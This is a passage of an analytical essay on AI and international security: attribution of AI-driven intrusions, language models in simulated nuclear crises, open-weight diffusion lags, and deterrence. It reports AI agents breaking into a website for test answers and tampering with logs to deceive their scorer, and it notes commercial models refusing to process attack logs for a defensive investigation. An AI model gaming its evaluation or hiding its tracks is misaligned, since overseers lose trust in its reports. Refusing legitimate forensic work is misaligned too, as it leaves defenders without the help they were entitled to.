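Investigators have a better record than this suggests. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, writes that states have become better at attribution and that, "contrary to conventional wisdom", much of the significant activity has been attributed. The work remains tedious. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) has a section headed "Confident attribution becomes impossible". The Hugging Face case is evidence against so strong a claim, since the source of the attack was publicly known ten days after it began.

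AI may also speed up the investigation. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. In hours, rather than the usual days, the agents reconstructed the sequence of events and separated real damage from decoys, but they did not identify who was behind the intrusion. The company had first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack records, so it had to switch to a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself.

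AI may also be weakening one of the main sources of evidence for attribution. Analysts recognise hacking groups partly by the tools they prefer and the order in which they do things. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), named after the industry term "advanced persistent threats" for such groups, considers attackers who hand the work to agents that can imitate any group and draw on the same set of tools whichever one they imitate. It concludes that the habits of different groups could converge, which would make attribution significantly harder. The Hugging Face agents also tried to tamper with logs, which investigators depend on. Greenblatt's summary says they wanted to deceive the software that was scoring their test, so they were not trying to frame anyone.

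A stronger argument for optimism is that attribution need not be certain. Deterrence holds whenever *a* is greater than *G* / (*s* × *w* × *C*). With the invented nuclear figures from before, that is 100 / (0.95 × 0.9 × 1,000), or about 0.12, so a one-in-eight chance of being identified would be enough to deter. This fits Lindsay's view that the gravest attacks are the easiest to deter. With the sabotage figures, where *w* is 0.3 and *C* is 200, the required value is about 1.7, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the victim became much more willing to respond, raising *w* to 0.8, the required value would fall to about 0.63.

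That last figure is attainable, but *w* tends to fall as *a* falls, so a government that is only 63% sure may still hold back. Few people would want a government to launch a nuclear reply on a one-in-eight suspicion, and it can deter at those odds only if its rivals think it might launch one.

A government can more easily change the attacker's beliefs. In a scenario in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), the attacking state studies how well its intended victim can detect and attribute an intrusion before deciding what to do. A government that visibly invests in forensics, and occasionally shows what it can do, raises the attacker's estimate of *a*. This works on states that plan their attacks, but not on AI agents that start one without instructions.

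### What the companies' experience leaves open

The best documented of these cases took place between companies in peacetime. Hugging Face could not have retaliated militarily, and OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to own up quickly. The cases show how long identification can take and that an owner may not know what its agents are doing. They give no direct evidence about *w*, because no government had to decide whether to strike back.

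Governments might do better at attribution than the companies did. They have spies and intercepted communications, which Hugging Face lacked, and these might reveal that a rival's officials were confused by an attack and had not ordered it. Governments also track political motives, so an intrusion that serves no purpose of the suspected state, such as a raid on a website for the answers to a test, would look strange to an experienced analyst.

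But a crisis would remove much of what helped the July 2026 incident end well. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) notes that an American model attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model to defend itself. If the victim had been a Chinese company during a confrontation over Taiwan, its investigators would have found the name of an American server in their records. The US government could not have truthfully explained why for a week, because OpenAI did not yet know. The accurate explanation, that the agents had been trying to pass an exam, would have come on the ninth day and been hard to believe, so the governments would have needed a trusted way to communicate it.

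Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win. They add that third parties could use AI to deceive the two rivals on a large scale. In both situations, a government would be making decisions about war before anyone had begun to investigate.

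## Simulated nuclear crises and the speed of decisions

Tracing the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents took nine days, a delay that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 would have allowed. On October 16, aides showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers debated how to respond. Many of them first favored an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and on October 28 Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and that Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

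On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun, though he could not launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

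How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On a calm day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is only about 0.1% likely to be real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis, when they are closest to war, and checking the alarm takes time.

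AI Frontiers says that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a strike and choose a response, and warns that boost-glide weapons cut this to less than ten. A rocket launches the weapon, which then glides and manoeuvres towards its target with the help of AI, so radar detects it late. The essay probably overstates the change. Satellites can still detect the rocket's heat, so the defender mainly loses the ability to tell where the weapon is going. Short flight times are also not new. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. AI adds the prospect of battles in which each side responds to the other within seconds.

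### Flash war

Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls the worst result of this a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious damage before people can understand what is happening and stop it. For example, one navy's software might treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire on the jammer, and the other navy's software might respond by attacking the ships that fired. The two navies would then be in a battle that neither government had approved, even though each program was doing what its owner had approved.

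He takes the name from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, when investors in the American stock market were nervous, a large automated order to sell futures contracts was placed. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly sold them on to one another, other buyers withdrew, and the Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

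Neither remedy would be available in a war. The exchange could impose a pause because everyone was trading on it, but no authority can make two navies stop, and nobody can cancel a strike that has sunk a ship. Rivals could agree in advance that their weapons would hold fire for a set time after an unexplained clash. But each would have to trust that the other's software would work as agreed, and a side that expected to win the fight might prefer not to wait.

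Brundage expects armed forces to automate anyway, because competition will make caution too great a disadvantage. The flash wars he describes can also include people, who may remain formally in charge but rely so heavily on AI recommendations that they act at the machine's pace. What AI would recommend in a nuclear crisis therefore matters, and researchers have tried to find out.

### The King's College London games

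In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

The two countries loosely resemble the superpowers around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. The games used seven crisis scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a contest over rare minerals, a plot to overthrow the government and a report that the enemy was preparing a first strike. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

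On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne adapted the 30 available actions from the ladder of escalation that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting line. The rest ran from diplomatic protests through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear threats, limited nuclear strikes and all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. To imitate the confusion of war, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and it told only the side whose move it had changed.

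The last three columns show the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Games won | "Tactical use" or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against the other models and reached "tactical use" in only 17% of its games. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed between the two sets of games.

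Only 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats led the opponent to choose a milder action on the next turn. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Credible threats did not reliably prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible escalated so fast that their game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

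### What the 95% counts

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Press reports described this as nuclear use 95% of the time, but the share of individual decisions was far lower. One of his tables lists 28 choices at that level, excluding any made on the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also chosen that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or roughly one in nine.

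All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

The label "tactical use" is too broad. It appears to cover every action from a limited strike upwards, including two that are only threats, one to destroy cities and one a final warning. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had carried out a strike. Even if no strike followed in any of them, at least 17 of the 21 games (81%) included a strike, which is lower than the headline figure but still worrying.

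A more serious objection is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities earned little until one side had used a nuclear weapon. No one could retaliate for a strike on the last turn because the game was over, and two games ended with such a strike. In the deterrence condition, the chance of retaliation, *w*, was zero on that turn, so the expected harm from retaliation was zero however destructive the opponent's arsenal was. A real government that destroys a city on the day of a deadline still has to face the consequences afterward.

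The prompts pushed in the same direction. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that the side striking first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Payne answers that the models received the same stories and played both countries, yet behaved very differently from one another, so the prompts did not dictate the outcome. He is right that the models differed, but comparing them would not reveal whether a story had made all three more aggressive.

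### Other experiments, other answers

Concern about language models in crises predates Payne's games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight imaginary nations interact for 14 simulated days, with a single model playing all of them. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each model ten times in each of three starting scenarios. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. Nuclear use was rare. The model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained on human ratings, which companies use to make their products better behaved.

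Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%, while giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. They conclude that it is premature to restrict language models in national security work. Nuclear actions fell to zero under the de-escalation instruction, but there had been only about six in the ten baseline runs. The model's sensitivity to instructions also means that a different prompt could make it escalate more.

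The language of a prompt can change whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. The model's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned civilians, although the prompt never did. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

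The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It put 151 multiple-choice scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats made up 8 to 22%. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

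GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes the effect of the test design easy to see.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against a nuclear-armed rival | "Tactical use" or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Game that ends on a stated turn | "Tactical use" or higher in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, with no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |
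| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers |

Part of the contrast arises because a small risk in each choice adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. A model that looks restrained when it answers a single question could therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis. The rest of the contrast presumably comes from differences in the rules, stories and opponents, so a single percentage would be a misleading measure of how often AI chooses nuclear war.

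The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players. The best-known comparison with people is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and others, in which national-security experts and language models played the same crisis between the United States and China. The players had two moves and had to protect an American carrier group without letting the crisis escalate. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive. The game offered no nuclear options, so we can't tell from it whether the same experts would have been more restrained under Payne's rules. Models may, as Payne suggests, lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev, but people playing a game also lack most of that fear.

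### Whether a government would listen

AI Frontiers agrees that the headlines reported Payne's result accurately but argues that the result predicts nothing, because governments are unlikely to let an AI decide on nuclear war. Such a system would have no records of nuclear wars to train on, and an enemy could manipulate the data it relied on. Politicians do not willingly give up their most important decision, and autocrats are even less willing to do so. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, can order a launch.

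The essay also questions whether armed forces need this kind of help. AI is good at finding thousands of small, moving targets, and American and Israeli forces used it for this in the 2026 war with Iran. But nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose them in advance. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, and none of the requests concerned nuclear decisions.

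These are good reasons to think that no leader will hand over launch authority, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will have no influence on the decision. Jensen and colleagues expect language models to shape the assessments and options that reach leaders, whoever makes the final choice. In 24% of their escalation prompts, the same model selected a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model for advice might give the president the option of making a nuclear threat without realising that running the prompt again would have left it out.

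The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI makes nuclear war more likely through its effects on people. AI fuels an arms race, helps to deceive leaders, some of whom have already fallen for forged images, and gives them less time to decide. The essay adds that no country will reveal its military AI in advance, so rival systems will probably first meet in a live confrontation. Despite its reassuring title, the essay comes close to Brundage's position. Both expect automated fighting with conventional weapons to leave leaders in a crisis they have had no time to understand.

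### Buying time with better warning

AI could also give leaders more time. Sarah Kreps hopes that AI will help governments predict one another, and the same hope applies to warning systems. Software that compared the satellite images with the angle of the sun and the radar data might have shown Petrov within seconds that he was looking at clouds, and his superiors could have spent the rest of the half hour confirming it.

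Suppose better analysis reduced the invented warning system's false alarms from one day in a thousand to one in 100,000. If a false alarm did occur in a crisis, leaders would be 99.9% sure that the attack was real, and an officer with Petrov's doubts would find it hard to persuade anyone. Their confidence would be justified if the error rate really were one in 100,000. But the designers of the Soviet satellites had not foreseen the sunlight on the clouds, and the designers of an AI system could also miss something that first happens during a confrontation.

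The saved minutes help only if governments use them to deliberate. A country with secure retaliatory forces can take that time, but one that fears losing its missiles in an attack may use the same software's faster analysis to launch sooner.

### Perimeter and the promises of human control

The Soviet Union responded to the fear of a surprise attack by automating part of its retaliation. Its system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. According to the usual accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the General Staff was still communicating. If there had been explosions and the General Staff had stopped communicating, authority would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners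 reportedly considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubted an alarm could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if he died. But Moscow kept it secret, so it could not deter Americans who had never heard of it. The secrecy also weakens AI Frontiers' argument that public outrage would stop any leader from automating nuclear decisions, because the public would have to find out first.

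In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, they agreed so easily because neither would have considered the alternative. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a commitment in some form: the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Russia. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

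Russia's commitment is hard to interpret. In 2011 the commander of its strategic missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia could technically keep both the system and the promise, because the officers in the bunker are human. By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may be a standing order to officers rather than a description of a machine. Either way, North Korea is warning its enemies that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation.

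The promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the preparation for it. An AI system could raise the alarm, judge the enemy's intentions and draw up the options, as long as a person then chose among them. The promises also set no minimum time for that choice. A president with six minutes and a single recommendation would satisfy them as fully as Kennedy would have with thirteen days in the Cuban missile crisis.

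## Open-weight models and the spread of capability

Eight decades after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons, so only nine governments would need to promise to keep people in charge of launches. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years after the United States, and Britain seven years after. France and China followed in the 1960s, and North Korea, the most recent, in 2006.

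AI models can spread much faster than nuclear weapons did. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. Thousands of people can get it on the same day. A balance among AI powers would have to hold despite a kind of spread that never happened with nuclear weapons.

### What is scarce and what is not

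A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call these materials excludable, because the few who have them can keep them from everyone else, and argue that AI has no equivalent. They exaggerate the contrast a little by treating the materials as rare minerals. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack the industry to enrich it or make plutonium from it. Scarcity also only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany, which are under American protection and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have enrichment plants but have chosen not to build bombs.

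Advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this part of the nuclear comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Chips are a finite physical input, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power. Skilled researchers are scarce too, but they can change employers, and according to The Cipher Brief essay, China produces about half of them.

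The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once somebody has trained a model, because the model can then be copied, whereas every bomb needs its own fissile material. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Other countries would not notice that drive being shipped, though Klyman and Piliero point out that they can easily notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges.

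A follower can also build its own model with much less computation than the leader used. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. One way to save computation is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Many people think Chinese companies have relied on it, but several of those companies deny it.

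### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By this measure, the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

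The measured lag depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If an open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

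Epoch warns that both of its estimates are probably too low. The estimates leave out models without enough public test results, and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. Developers of open models also seem to tune them more aggressively for well-known benchmarks.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same weakness when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026. The model seemed about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI estimated from its own set of benchmarks that it was about eight months behind. On a public science test, the model answered 90% of questions correctly, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44%, compared with GPT-5.5's 78%.

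CAISI's method, which comes from school examinations, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. The eight-month lag reflects a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 200-point difference triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

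The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking and concentrates on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

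The institute trusts the network result less because it has only a few such networks and no one defends them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. It declines to predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

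Later figures are mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag in hacking, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the same Kimi model scored 47 on a widely used index, compared with 65 for the leading American model. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag of three to six months to grow to as much as nine, because American rules have made it harder to rent advanced chips in Asia and American companies have improved their defences against distillation.

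| Measured by | Period or model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
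| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days |

The table can't show whether the gap is closing, because the rows use different tests and different definitions of catching up. But every estimate is below nine months, while the Soviet Union took 49 months to catch up with the American bomb.

### The argument against non-proliferation

Horowitz and Kahn give two more reasons why the nuclear model does not suit AI. Nuclear technology has one use that matters greatly to international politics, while AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. Nuclear weapons also have what they call binary value. A state either has them or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance.

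Horowitz and Kahn conclude that an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail. The nuclear regime is in effect an export cartel, which works only if it controls something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chip controls can delay the spread of AI capability, but smugglers have already taken many Nvidia chips to China, and the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. If open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, a state will not need to stockpile the best chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen the bodies that already set standards in each field, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

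Klyman and Piliero had reached a similar conclusion nine months earlier, but they expected more from chip controls, which they thought could limit who builds the most advanced models. They doubted that anyone could contain a model after its release, since people can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. They also noted that inspectors can tell a civilian reactor programme from a military one because only bomb-makers need bomb-grade uranium. AI has no equivalent test, since a system that helps discover drugs might also help design a nerve agent.

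Horowitz and Kahn are less persuasive about the danger from individuals. They compare AI's contribution to the spread of weapons of mass destruction with that of a larger supply of physics PhDs, which nobody regulates like weapons. But a model can be copied overnight, while a physicist takes years to train. Standards bodies also have little power over people who do not want to comply, since a criminal can use a downloaded model without the kind of permission an airline needs to fly.

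Their point about binary value implies, though they do not say so, that fast diffusion does less to equalise the powers than the short lags suggest. In the nuclear case, a follower that reached the leader's old level had most of what it needed, since a bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1985. But in AI, a follower that reaches the leader's level of a year ago may have little protection against the leader's current systems.

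### More parties, some of them without territory

In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier. A year later, the field had grown. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot and the French company Mistral published the weights of new models in the same week. The Cipher Brief essay cites more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models that others have derived from them.

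Most of these users are harmless, and most of the rest are too weak to threaten a state's existence. But they will include some criminals and terrorists, and people who have little for a government to destroy are hard to deter. In the earlier sabotage example, a state with 200 to lose could expect to lose 30 by attacking, while a gang with 20 to lose would expect to lose 3. Even if identification and retaliation were certain, the gang would lose only 20.

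The number of holders also matters, because deterrence has to work on each of them. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a 1% chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one uses it that year is about 9% with nine holders and 63% with a hundred. These figures are invented, and real groups influence one another, but an arrangement that is tolerable with nine governments can fail with a few hundred groups, even if each group is as cautious as each government.

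Governments can threaten whoever shelters the attackers. Klyman and Piliero suggest a version of this for AI, modeled on the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states answerable for what their companies do in space. This would give governments a reason to police their own developers. It would work less well against a group that downloads a foreign model and rents computers in several countries. The United States' war on the Taliban in 2001 also shows that a host may refuse to give up the people it shelters, even under a very serious threat.

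A small group could do the most harm by starting a war between two large powers. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war and worried that a minor nuclear state might provoke one. Open-weight models make such a provocation easier to attempt and harder to investigate. Investigators who identify the model used in an intrusion learn almost nothing about who ran it, because anyone could have downloaded the model.

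UK AISI stresses that nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws.

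The delay is also evidence that diffusion is not inevitable. People can copy the best open models only because a few companies with a lot of computing power choose to publish them. If Moonshot, Z.ai and others stopped, by choice or on Beijing's orders, outsiders would have to steal new models or train their own. Existing copies would remain but gradually fall behind newer models.

### What a copy is worth without computing power

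Running a model as large as Kimi K3 requires enough chips to hold it in memory, about twenty of Nvidia's H200s at one byte per parameter. A gang can rent twenty chips, but a company with 200,000 of them can run ten thousand times as many copies. The company therefore has much more power in work that benefits from scale, such as scientific research or searching all the world's software for flaws, even though both have the same model.

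Scale matters less to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, attackers are limited by the model's ability, not by a lack of computing power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack on the same network in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

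In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, the need for data-centre chips will delay an individual user's access to that level of performance by only some months.

Jeffrey Ding's finding that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread through an economy suggests a much longer delay. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. A country that downloads a model today will need engineers, data and reorganised institutions before the model adds much to its economy or its army.

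Ding's argument is strong for national power but weak for sabotage. A ransomware group doesn't need to rebuild factories to benefit from a better model, so it can use one the day it is released. The ability to do harm therefore spreads within months, while the wealth and military strength that make a state a great power may take decades to follow. The result would be the same few great powers and many more actors able to harm them, which is not what people usually mean by a multipolar balance.

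Even this delay may shrink. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks customers pay Anthropic for. Adoption is probably easiest in programming, since programmers already work on computers and can change tools in a day.

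### Whether quick diffusion helps a balance

If no one can keep a monopoly on AI capability, no one can use it to dominate the rest. In a related argument, Kenneth Waltz held in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than no spread or rapid spread, because each new owner would have reason to be cautious. He assumed that new owners could retaliate and had a country to lose, so his argument is little reassurance about a rapid spread to people who cannot retaliate and have no country to lose.

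Diffusion can still weaken the motive for preventive war. In the earlier two-year example, the declining state would have waited if it had expected its chance of winning to fall less sharply. A rival that expects to catch up within months has a similar reason to wait.

However, short leads are hard to judge. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of one kind of web programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how this upset American leaders, who had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. A week later the British and American testers published results showing that Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking. A government that had acted on the web programming results would have misjudged the part of the balance of power that mattered most to its security.

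Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face used a Chinese model in responding to the July 2026 break-in, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies as GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a software company with its own AI specialists, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital could do.

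Diffusion would protect the balance of power least if a company's AI began rapidly improving itself, the situation that worries people most. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, which they consider an ambiguous and unproven idea, could give its first owner a lasting advantage. A company with a self-improving AI would have strong reasons to stop publishing and to limit what outsiders could learn from its models. Even if its rivals stayed only four months behind, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress would make that gap equivalent to forty months at the old pace, not much less than the 49 months of the American atomic monopoly.

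## Missile submarines and the survival of nuclear retaliation

A state that fell forty months behind a self-improving rival might find most of its weapons outclassed, but it could still have nuclear missiles. They would protect it only if enough survived a first strike, and those on submarines are the most likely to survive.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why submarines are so hard to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so searchers rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. A submarine can stay submerged for months and carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one that survived could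 destroy much of a large country.

### Ten submarines

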